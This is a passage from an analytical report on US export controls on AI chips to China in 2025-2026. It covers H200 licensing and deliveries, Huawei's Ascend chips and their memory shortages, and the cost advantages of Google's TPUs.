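| TPP per dollar (H20 = 1) | 1 | about 3 | about 5 |

The last row is approximate. It assumes that an H20 costs $12,500, an H200 costs $30,000, and the B30A offers the same value for money as the B300.

The H200 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20, so it lacks the H20's main weakness, which is pre-training. It is also better at inference. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, the H200 can generate up to 67 tokens per second for one user, compared with 56 on the H20, and its larger memory holds 54 users' conversations instead of 20.

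TPP overstates the difference between the H200 and the B30A. The B30A's TPP is 77% higher because it supports 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 doesn't. At 8 bits, the B30A is only 14% faster, and the H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth. A Chinese developer that trained its models at 8 bits would have lost fairly little by getting H200s instead of B30As.

Supply was a stronger reason to treat the two chips differently. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reports that the H200 had become scarce because Nvidia was concentrating its production on Blackwell, the B30A's generation, and on Blackwell's successor, Rubin. An older chip also loses value quickly for a developer trying to keep up with the leaders. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year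 since 2018. At that rate, a cluster that can complete a leading run in three months would need more than a year to complete a leading run of the following year.

The Institute for Progress forecast how B30A sales would affect the American lead in AI. *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead*, a news report on its analysis, describes a best case in which the US exported no powerful chips in 2026 and had 30 times as much AI computing power as China. In a middle scenario with limited exports, the US had four times as much. In the worst case, with sales of the B30A and comparable chips from other American companies, China added more computing power that year than the US did. Because the US never allowed B30A sales, nobody can check these forecasts directly.

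### The rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the H200 decision into law on 15 January 2026. Exporters still needed a licence, but for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, BIS would now review applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Unlike the 2023 thresholds, the new ones covered memory bandwidth.

Both limits seem to fit AMD's MI325X more closely than the H200. The MI325X performs about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 20,920, and has a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The H200 is about a quarter below each limit. The public debate was mostly about Nvidia, but the rule also opened the way for the MI325X, which has 32% more arithmetic speed and 25% more memory bandwidth than the H200. The B30A would have exceeded the TPP limit by a third, but without its 4-bit mode it would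 have had a TPP of 18,000 and met both limits.

But Nvidia could not respond by designing another chip for China, because the policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. For each product, BIS also limits the total TPP a company can export to China and Macau to half the total it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to those customers, it can send 500,000 to China, but it can send none of a chip that has no American customers. The count starts when the product first went on sale, so a chip that has sold well in the US for two years begins with a large allowance.

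The exporter must also show that it has enough supply in the US, and that sales to China will not delay American orders for any of its advanced chips. This could have become a problem for Nvidia, which had told Chinese customers it would add H200 production capacity. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so extra H200s could take factory capacity from chips that American customers wanted.

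Before each shipment leaves, an independent American laboratory tests a sample that it selects itself, to confirm that the chips do not exceed the specifications in the licence application. The testing must take place in the United States, and the new policy applies only to exports from there, so Nvidia has to bring its chips from Taiwan to the United States before sending them to China.

That detour lets the US government charge a 25% tariff when the chips enter the country. Trump had said that the government would receive a quarter of the revenue, but the BIS rule contains no such payment. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that using a tariff instead may be a way around the legal ban on charging fees for export licences. The White House had announced a similar arrangement for the H20 in August 2025, with a 15% share.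 The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that some former officials objected to trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions.

The last set of conditions concerns the buyers. They may not be military or intelligence users, use the chips for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, or let anyone in those categories use the chips remotely. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening customers, and list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

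A company that rents out the chips also may not transfer the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the exporter's licence application, unless BIS agrees. Taken literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing an open-weight model trained on licensed H200s, since anyone could download the weights. BIS would have trouble enforcing this inside China. It may check the exporter's statements by any method it considers appropriate, but the rule does not set up regular inspections of Chinese data centres.

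The checks did not always work well. BIS cleared a company called New Matrix to receive H200s, but The New York Times found no office equipment or staff at its listed address, a building in an industrial park near Beijing. *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, Cybernews' summary of the investigation, adds that the company's owners had ties to a private equity firm the US had restricted in 2024. Two analysts suspected New Matrix was a front.

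### How many chips the US licensed

Nvidia had hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s to China from existing stock by mid-February 2026. On 24 February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

The licensing figures became public on 19 November, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released data that it had received from the administration. Companies had asked to export 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868, or 26%. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) and Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, between them give figures for six groups of buyers:

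| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total licensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | about 75,000 | about 75,000 | about 150,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | about 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Didi | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | not broken down | not broken down | 43,000 |
| BYD | not broken down | not broken down | 4,000 |
| All others | not broken down | not broken down | about 358,000 |

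BIS was probably applying a limit of 75,000 chips for each buyer and supplier, since that number comes up so often. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Alibaba received fewer than the roughly 950,000 chips it had requested, whereas Tencent, Baidu and BYD received everything they asked for.

Four of these buyers are on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to China's military. The Pentagon added Tencent in January 2025, more than a year before the rule appeared, and Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June 2026, after BIS had approved their licences. The list does not itself prohibit exports, and BIS uses its own definition of a military user, but the administration still licensed chips for Tencent when it was already on the list.

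An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because the two chips have the same 8-bit speed. An MI325X counts as 1.32. If all the licences were for these two models, the approved chips total between 950,000 and 1.08 million H100-equivalents, depending on how many of the unitemised chips came from AMD. That is more than four times the arithmetic capacity of the 1.5 million H20s that Chinese companies had bought by April 2025.

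### How many chips arrived

Chips licensed for sale have not necessarily been delivered. Mathur reports that the committee's documents marked the itemised orders as "not shipped". At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She appears to have counted licensed chips as sold and to have attributed AMD's share to Nvidia.

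Nvidia's revenue gives a better estimate. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips and related products to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this covers all Hopper-generation products, including the H20. At $25,000 to $35,000 per H200, the revenue corresponds to between 69,000 and 96,000 chips. Sales to China in the previous quarter, when it first let some of the chips in, were below 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which was probably less than $1.1 billion, or at most 44,000 more chips. Nvidia's total is therefore between about 70,000 and 140,000 H200s, and any H20s in the figures would lower the amount of compute. AMD has not published a comparable number.

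CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story, gives a lower figure for individual buyers. Unnamed sources told Reuters that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. Small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries, and another 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for the Chinese government to let them into the mainland.

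The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Those chips would be worth at least $15 billion, more than four times the most Nvidia could have earned from China over the two quarters. Nvidia may not record a sale until the customer takes delivery, or the two people who described the stockpile may have been wrong about its size. Either way, Chinese developers could not use chips held in a Hong Kong warehouse.

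| Stage | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Companies requested (December 2025 to May 2026) | 3.4 million | 3.4 to 4.5 million |
| BIS licensed | 879,868 | 0.95 to 1.08 million |
| In storage in Hong Kong, according to Reuters' sources | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Nvidia sold by late October 2026 (estimate from revenue) | 70,000 to 140,000 | 70,000 to 140,000 |

A company that did receive 10,000 H200s could still carry out the 90-day training run worked out in the first section, which is eight times as large as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. With the 75,000 that BIS licensed Nvidia to sell to Alibaba, the run could be seven or eight times larger again. But even Nvidia's highest plausible H200 sales would give China less arithmetic capacity than it had already bought in H20s.

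On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jensen Huang, who had campaigned hardest for the sales, had lost his position as chief executive the week before and regained it later that month.

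### The case for selling and the critics' reply

Trump said that selling the H200 would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*. If a Chinese company buys an H200, Huawei may lose an order, and the buyer's programmers keep writing software for Nvidia's CUDA. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials also hoped to slow China's efforts to become independent while withholding Blackwell and Rubin chips.

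Huang also made a commercial argument. In the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025), he said that restrictions had not slowed China and that the Chinese would no longer accept degraded chips. He was right that the Chinese government had turned against the H20, but Chinese companies have kept buying weaker hardware when they could get it. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, graphics cards slow enough to export legally, at a list price of over $35 billion. The H200 brought in far less. Its best quarter produced about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and a 25% charge on the whole $2.4 billion would have earned the US government $600 million.

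Critics doubted that the sales would hurt Huawei. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argued that the administration had overestimated the company. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, he wrote that Huawei's recent progress came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next chip would be worse because Chinese factories would have to make it. *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China* quotes a critic who expected the Chinese government to create demand for Huawei's chips whatever Nvidia sold.

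That prediction has held up well. The Chinese government has limited imports to protect its own industry, and it reportedly wanted companies to use domestic chips for inference and save the H200 for training. Nvidia could take customers from Huawei only as far as Beijing allowed, so US approval did little to put the administration's theory into practice.

Critics also argued that H200 sales would strengthen China's capabilities. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress in January that the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) placed more weight on quantity. It argued that a few hundred thousand H200s would matter much less than several million, because more chips lead to better AI products, which bring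 in money for further research. It cited an Institute for Progress estimate that China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year without export restrictions.

Demand seems to have been at least that strong. Companies applied to export 3.4 million chips in six months, although some may have asked for more than they wanted because they expected cuts. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times its price a year earlier. But the estimate assumed unrestricted sales, and both governments imposed restrictions. Deliveries fell well below even the smaller of Carnegie's two quantities, so the events of 2026 provide little evidence of what several million H200s would have done for China's developers or its armed forces.

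AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which the US would allow sales only of chips no better than those China can already make in commercial quantities, and would limit how many are sold. The H200 did not meet the first condition in December 2025, when Chinese companies had nothing to match it. The January rule limits numbers, but it ties the limit to Nvidia's and AMD's sales in the United States, so the more H200s American companies have bought, the more Nvidia may send to China, regardless of how much computing power China already has.

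## Huawei's Ascend: building a national alternative

Huawei, a telecoms and smartphone company based in Shenzhen, leads the Chinese government's effort to replace Nvidia. It will probably make about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, with less than 4% of the combined computing power of the chips Nvidia makes that year. US controls on chipmaking machines and memory explain much of the gap. But US controls on Nvidia's sales have also helped Huawei by removing its strongest competitor from the Chinese market.

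### From the 910B to the 980

Huawei launched its first Ascend chip in 2018 and the Ascend 910 in 2019, according to *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by a senior Huawei executive. The line became well known with the 910C, which went into mass production in early 2025. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) describes the 910C as two 910B chips in one package.

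Xu also gave dates and specifications for the next three generations. Huawei has since revised some of them and added a fourth generation. The table's figures for the 980 and for Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, come from *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site.

| Chip | Available | 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | TPP | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, TB/s |
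|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | early 2025 | no 8-bit floating-point mode | about 12,500 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2,000 | 16,000 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | late 2028 | 4,000 | 32,000 | not announced | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7,200 | 112,000 | 384 | 38.4 |
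| Nvidia H200 | on sale | 1,979 | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 17,500 | 140,000 | 288 | 22 |

The figures for the 960DT through the 980 are Huawei's own projections for chips that nobody outside the company can test yet. The 980's TPP looks close to Rubin's only because of its 4-bit mode. At 8 bits, the 980 would have 41% of Rubin's speed and arrive three years later, although it would have far more memory bandwidth.

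Published figures can mislead even for chips already on sale. On paper, the 910C has 79% of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), but the Council on Foreign Relations reports that DeepSeek's researchers found it delivers about 60% of the H100's performance. Huawei announced the 950PR with 128 GB of memory, but the card it launched in March 2026 has 112 GB. *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026), however, mentions suggestions that Huawei has deliberately understated its chips' power to avoid attracting more restrictions.

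The 950 stands out in the table because it has 36% less TPP than the chip it succeeds. Huawei had lost access to the factory that made many of the 910C's processors, so it had to design the 950 for a Chinese factory.

### An earlier chip and a smaller machine

On 17 September 2026, Huawei brought forward the release of its Ascend 960DT chip from the end of 2027 to the first quarter of that year. It also brought forward the release of the 960DT's sister chip, the 960PR, by one quarter, to the third quarter of 2027. Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) cites media reports that development had gone faster than expected.

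Huawei's new schedule contradicts a prominent forecast. In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that Huawei would have nothing better than the H200 for two years. If Huawei keeps to the schedule, in early 2027 it will have a chip with the H200's arithmetic speed and twice its memory bandwidth. However, Huawei could launch the chip on time and still make few of them, and it did not explain how it would overcome its manufacturing problems.

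At the same event, Huawei presented the Atlas 960E SuperPoD, a machine for the new chips. A SuperPoD links many servers so closely that they work like one computer. According to Huawei's press release, published by newswit as *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), the 960E holds up to 4,096 chips and performs 8 exaflops at 8 bits (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops). A year earlier, Xu had promised a machine with 15,488 of these chips and 30 exaflops for the end of 2027.

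The new machine has no more computing power than the one Xu had announced for the previous generation, which was to link 8,192 of the 950DT. Huawei was still advertising that size at a trade fair in Barcelona in March 2026. But *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gave the previous generation's maximum as 1,024 chips. Huawei may be selling a smaller version than it first announced. Its September release does not mention the 15,488-chip machine, so the company may have cancelled it, postponed it or chosen to launch a smaller model first. Smaller machines let a supplier serve more customers when chips are scarce.

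### Where the supply chain is narrowest

Each Ascend chip needs processor dies (single pieces of silicon), memory, and a package that joins them. US controls affect the dies and the memory differently.

Huawei long relied on TSMC for the dies in its Ascend chips. US rules forbid Chinese companies to have advanced AI chips made abroad, but Huawei got around them by ordering through intermediaries. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, enough for about 1.5 million 910Cs. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and Korean memory, according to Epoch AI.

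The 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry, and here the controls on chipmaking machines matter most. Foundries use light to print circuits on silicon. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and SMIC cannot buy them because the US and its allies block their sale to China. It has to print the finest layers in several passes with older machines, which is slower, more expensive and more prone to error. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Rubin. SMIC's next process should increase its density by only about 20%.

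An immature process also wastes more silicon. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that escape them, called the yield, is

yield = e^(−area × defect density).

SMIC does not publish its defect density, but if it were 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the 910C's dies would work, compared with 45% of the 950's. Both chips use two dies, which measure about 665 square millimetres each in the 910C and about 400 in the 950. Ignoring waste at the edges, a standard 300-millimetre wafer would yield about 28 good dies of the larger size or 79 of the smaller, so the smaller design would yield 70% more working silicon per wafer. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank the dies, even though doing so made the new chip slower than the old one.

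Memory is scarcer still. The US banned exports of advanced HBM to China in December 2024, and Huawei has since lived on what it had stockpiled, what it could smuggle and what Chinese companies could make. Epoch AI estimated its 2026 output from these sources:

| Chip | Estimated output, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably from a Chinese maker |
| 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
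| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. Half avoid the shortage by using slower memory, which Huawei nevertheless calls HBM. The 910Cs depend on a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out this year, and most of it is an old type of memory that does not fit the 950DT.

Even Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 may be optimistic. It relies on two Chinese suppliers, CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary memory, and XMC, a smaller foundry. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume, and that nobody had confirmed any production on XMC's line. Huawei designs its own HBM but won't name the manufacturer. The estimate also assumes a version of the 950DT with 96 GB of memory, a third less than Huawei announced.

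The Chinese memory maker CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, a type of high-bandwidth memory that its Korean rivals have sold since 2024, in the last months of 2026. Only 20 to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix, according to *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters story in The Standard. In tests, CXMT's memory performed more like the previous generation.

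The machine controls also contribute to this shortage, because they made it harder for China to replace the banned foreign memory with its own. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT reportedly delays mass production of DDR5 chips to late 2025* (2025) explains that the 2022 rules stop toolmakers from supplying or maintaining equipment for memory as advanced as CXMT's.

Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to grow quickly, reducing Nvidia's advantage in usable memory from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, the 2028 figures imply that Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia that year if it used only Chinese memory. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as China makes would raise this to about 11%.

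### More chips in place of better ones

Huawei responds to the weakness of each chip by connecting more of them. Xu said openly that Chinese manufacturing would lag for a relatively long time and that Huawei had to build its machines from what Chinese factories could make.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, launched in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks and delivers about 300 petaflops at 16-bit precision. A single Nvidia rack with 72 B300 chips delivers about 160 petaflops, so Huawei uses more than five times as many chips for less than twice the speed. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the Huawei system draws about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as a 72-chip Nvidia rack, so it needs more than twice as much electricity for the same calculation.

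Comparing whole machines hides how much weaker each Ascend chip is. Xu said that the planned 8,192-chip system would have 6.7 times the computing power of an Nvidia system due in 2026, but also 56.8 times as many processors. By his figures, it would take more than eight Ascend chips to match one processor in the Nvidia system.

The links between chips use a lot of power. Copper cables can connect at most two cabinets, so larger machines need optical cables. According to Huawei's release, a 4,096-chip system would need 48,000 conventional optical modules, or about 12 per chip. Huawei instead used 5,500 of its own optical units, placed close to the processors, and says this saves more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 134 watts per chip, a third of what an H20 uses.

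Reliability also suffers, because more parts can fail. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cables, fails once in five years. A machine with 384 chips would then have a failure about every five days, one with 4,096 every 11 hours, and a cluster of 100,000 every 26 minutes. Operators have to save a training run's progress often and restart from the last saved point after a failure. Nvidia's customers have the same problem but need fewer chips. Huawei claims 99.8% availability for the Atlas 960E, which still amounts to about 17 hours of downtime a year.

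China can probably supply the electricity. The Council on Foreign Relations counts power generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States. Epoch AI also considers linking chips together the area where Huawei competes best with Nvidia today. But linking more chips doesn't ease the memory shortage, since each extra chip needs its own memory. Huawei says its design can connect as many as 512,000 chips in one cluster, which is more than all the 950DTs it is likely to make in 2026.

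### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates for 2025 differ. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that Huawei planned to double its 910C output to about 600,000 in 2026 and make up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line.

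| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Share of Nvidia's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | 5%, then 4%, then 2% |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | no figure | under 4% in 2026 |

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Each 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 chips. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked enough memory. The estimates also depend on analysts' guesses about how much TSMC silicon and Korean HBM Huawei had in storage.

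The Council on Foreign Relations treated 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, but Epoch AI later made the same number its main estimate. The lower figures for that year were therefore probably wrong. This error matters less because Nvidia's lead is so large. Even the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range puts Huawei at only 6% of Nvidia's compute in 2026. The Institute for Progress' best-case forecast is similar, a 30-fold American lead that year, although it compares countries rather than companies.

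Counting chips also exaggerates Huawei's growth. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is equivalent to the computing power of 880,000 H100s. If the 800,000 chips of 2025 were all 910Cs, they were equivalent to about 630,000 H100s. Output would then have risen by almost 90% in chips but only 40% in computing power, because most of the new chips are 950s, which have less computing power than 910Cs.

More favourable assessments focus on complete systems. Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan wrote that the "effective gap is narrowing" because of better packaging, networking and software, according to *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. He may be right about what a customer with a full SuperPoD can do, but few customers can get one, so this doesn't show that China as a whole is catching up.

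### Answers on Ascend, training on Nvidia

DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800s, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate of 950DTs for 2026, though delivery could continue into 2027. Together, the chips would match about 81,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and about 191,000 in memory bandwidth. At the latest price, they would cost around 40 billion yuan ($6 billion).

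DeepSeek wants these chips to run its models, and their specifications suit that purpose. With the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, a 950DT can write up to 56 tokens per second for one user, the same as an H20, and it reads a 10,000-token prompt in 1.4 seconds, compared with the H20's 4.7. The 950PR reads prompts equally fast but writes only 22 tokens per second. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage when a model reads the prompt, to save its scarce HBM for the chips that write the answers. In late November, DeepSeek updated its inference software for the 950DT, according to Inc. Russia.

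Huawei also sells the 950DT for training, but The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia's chips. Training depends more on arithmetic, where the 950DT is half as fast as an H100. CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, is also much less mature, and a developer who switches mid-project risks losing months. Huawei promised to publish most of CANN's code by the end of 2025 so that outside programmers could improve it.

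Huawei raised the price of the 950DT sharply before its launch. Bloomberg reported an increase of 60% in three months, to about 250,000 yuan ($37,300). Reuters reported an increase of 20 to 50% in two months, depending on the contract, in a story Mint published as *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. Both attributed the increase to the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese chipmakers pay several times as much for HBM on the grey market as foreign buyers do.

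At its increased price of $37,300, the Ascend 950DT offers little more than half the memory bandwidth per dollar of Nvidia's B300. It would have matched the B300 at the $20,000 that Epoch AI had assumed. But Chinese companies cannot legally buy the B300, and H200s in servers cost more than 750,000 yuan each on the mainland. For the same money, the 950DT offers about 2.5 times the H200's memory bandwidth and 1.5 times its arithmetic speed, though the real advantage is slightly smaller because the H200 price includes the rest of the server.

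Huawei is also seeking customers abroad, including in Malaysia and Egypt. In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations found no evidence of a large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran, and it argued that China makes too few chips to supply customers both at home and abroad. For now, Huawei's exports leave fewer Ascend chips for Chinese developers.

### Beijing's guidance and money

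The Chinese government has been pressing companies to replace Nvidia's products with domestic ones, and it obstructed purchases of both the H20 and the H200. It seems to have been protecting Huawei and other domestic suppliers, although it may also have been holding out for Blackwell. The Council on Foreign Relations called the refusal of the H20 almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That was reasonable at the time, but when the US then offered the much better H200, Beijing still kept most of them out.

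Huawei cannot meet the demand it already has, so companies that follow the guidance may end up with fewer chips rather than Chinese replacements. Beijing reportedly wants to reserve the H200 for training, which looks like an attempt to limit the harm from this policy.

Public money has supported the effort for more than a decade. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and a third round in 2024 raised another 344 billion. CXMT also has state backing, but it may soon need less. It raised 57.9 billion yuan when it listed in July 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. It also made a profit of 132 billion yuan in the first nine months of the year because of the worldwide memory shortage. That could pay for a lot of HBM equipment if foreign toolmakers were allowed to sell it.

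### Did US controls speed up the programme?

Much of China's effort to build its own AI chip industry predates the US export controls that critics say prompted it. The first Ascend appeared in 2018, a year before the US restricted Huawei's suppliers and four years before it limited AI chip exports. China's national chip fund is older still. XMC began building a production line for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in February 2024, and CXMT was developing HBM3E that same year, although the US did not ban HBM exports until December. The two companies may have expected the ban, but HBM was also becoming one of the most profitable products in the industry. China would almost certainly have tried to make both AI chips and HBM without American pressure.

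The controls on Nvidia's sales increased demand for Huawei's chips. They left a gap in a Chinese market worth about $50 billion, and Huawei filled part of it. DeepSeek would have had little reason to adapt its software to the Ascend if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted. This work will continue to help Huawei, because each model that runs well on its chips makes it easier for the next customer to choose them.

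The controls on manufacturing had the opposite effect. Huawei made the 910C with TSMC's factories and Korean memory, and its successor, the 950, made without them, has less computing power. If TSMC had been allowed to make the 950, the same area of silicon could have held about twice as many transistors. The Council on Foreign Relations therefore treats Huawei's difficulties as evidence that the controls work. The early 960DT shows that Huawei can still improve its designs under these limits, though better designs do not increase its supply of memory.

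The controls have probably increased Chinese spending on AI chips while reducing the computing power it buys. Huawei has raised prices by up to 60% and still lacks the parts to fill its orders, so keeping Nvidia out of China now increases Huawei's revenue more than its output. For the same reason, more H200 sales to China would not have reduced Huawei's production much in 2026. This could change around 2028 if Chinese factories make enough memory for Huawei to need more buyers. Restrictions on Nvidia's sales would then help Huawei expand, and the case for them would depend more on keeping the best chipmaking machines out of China.

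## Google's TPU and Nvidia's yearly releases: how American companies came to hold most of the compute

Huawei will probably make chips equal to about 880,000 H100s in 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. By the end of 2025, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute, and Google owned about a quarter, mainly because they spent more than anyone else. Google also saved money by designing its own chip, and Nvidia sold a better chip almost every year to buyers who could keep spending.

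### Why Google designed a chip and others followed

In 2013, Google's engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognising the speech with neural networks would double the computing its data centres had to do, according to their 2017 paper on the first TPU. ARPU, a technology blog, describes the early TPU as an obscure internal project meant to save money. The first version could only run models that had already been trained. The second could also train them, and Google began renting TPUs to cloud customers in 2018.

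In 2025 Google also offered complete TPU systems for sale. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted at least a million TPUs. Broadcom later named Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion order, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In April 2026 Anthropic secured another five gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. By comparison, all of OpenAI's data centres together had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

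Anthropic competes with Google's own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, so Google is supplying a rival with chips it could use itself. It probably does so for the revenue. IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* quotes a forecast that TPUs will bring Google's cloud business $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028.

Price was probably also the main reason other companies followed. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so a customer pays about $4 for every dollar a chip costs to make. Epoch AI's *Changelog* puts Broadcom's margin on TPUs at 50 to 65%, so Google pays between $2.00 and $2.90. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops its Trainium chips with help from outside design firms. Microsoft and Meta also have their own chips but have made far fewer. Meta plans to install three gigawatts of its chips by the end of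 2028, and OpenAI has a contract with Broadcom for 1.3 gigawatts of its own chips in 2027, part of a plan for 10 gigawatts by 2029.

### What a buyer saves and what it gives up

Epoch AI estimates what buyers pay for each type of chip. Dividing those prices by the chips' speed gives the cost of one H100-equivalent:

| Chip | Price per chip | 8-bit speed (H100 = 1) | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
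| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | $38,000 to $49,000 | 2.3 | $17,000 to $22,000 |
| Google TPU v5p | $6,000 | 0.46 | $13,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |

For the same peak speed, Google pays less than a fifth as much for the v6e as other companies pay for the H100. The real saving is smaller because the v6e has only 32 GB of memory, compared with the H100's 80 GB, so a large model needs more v6e chips. The prices also exclude servers, networks, and the salaries of Google's own designers and programmers.

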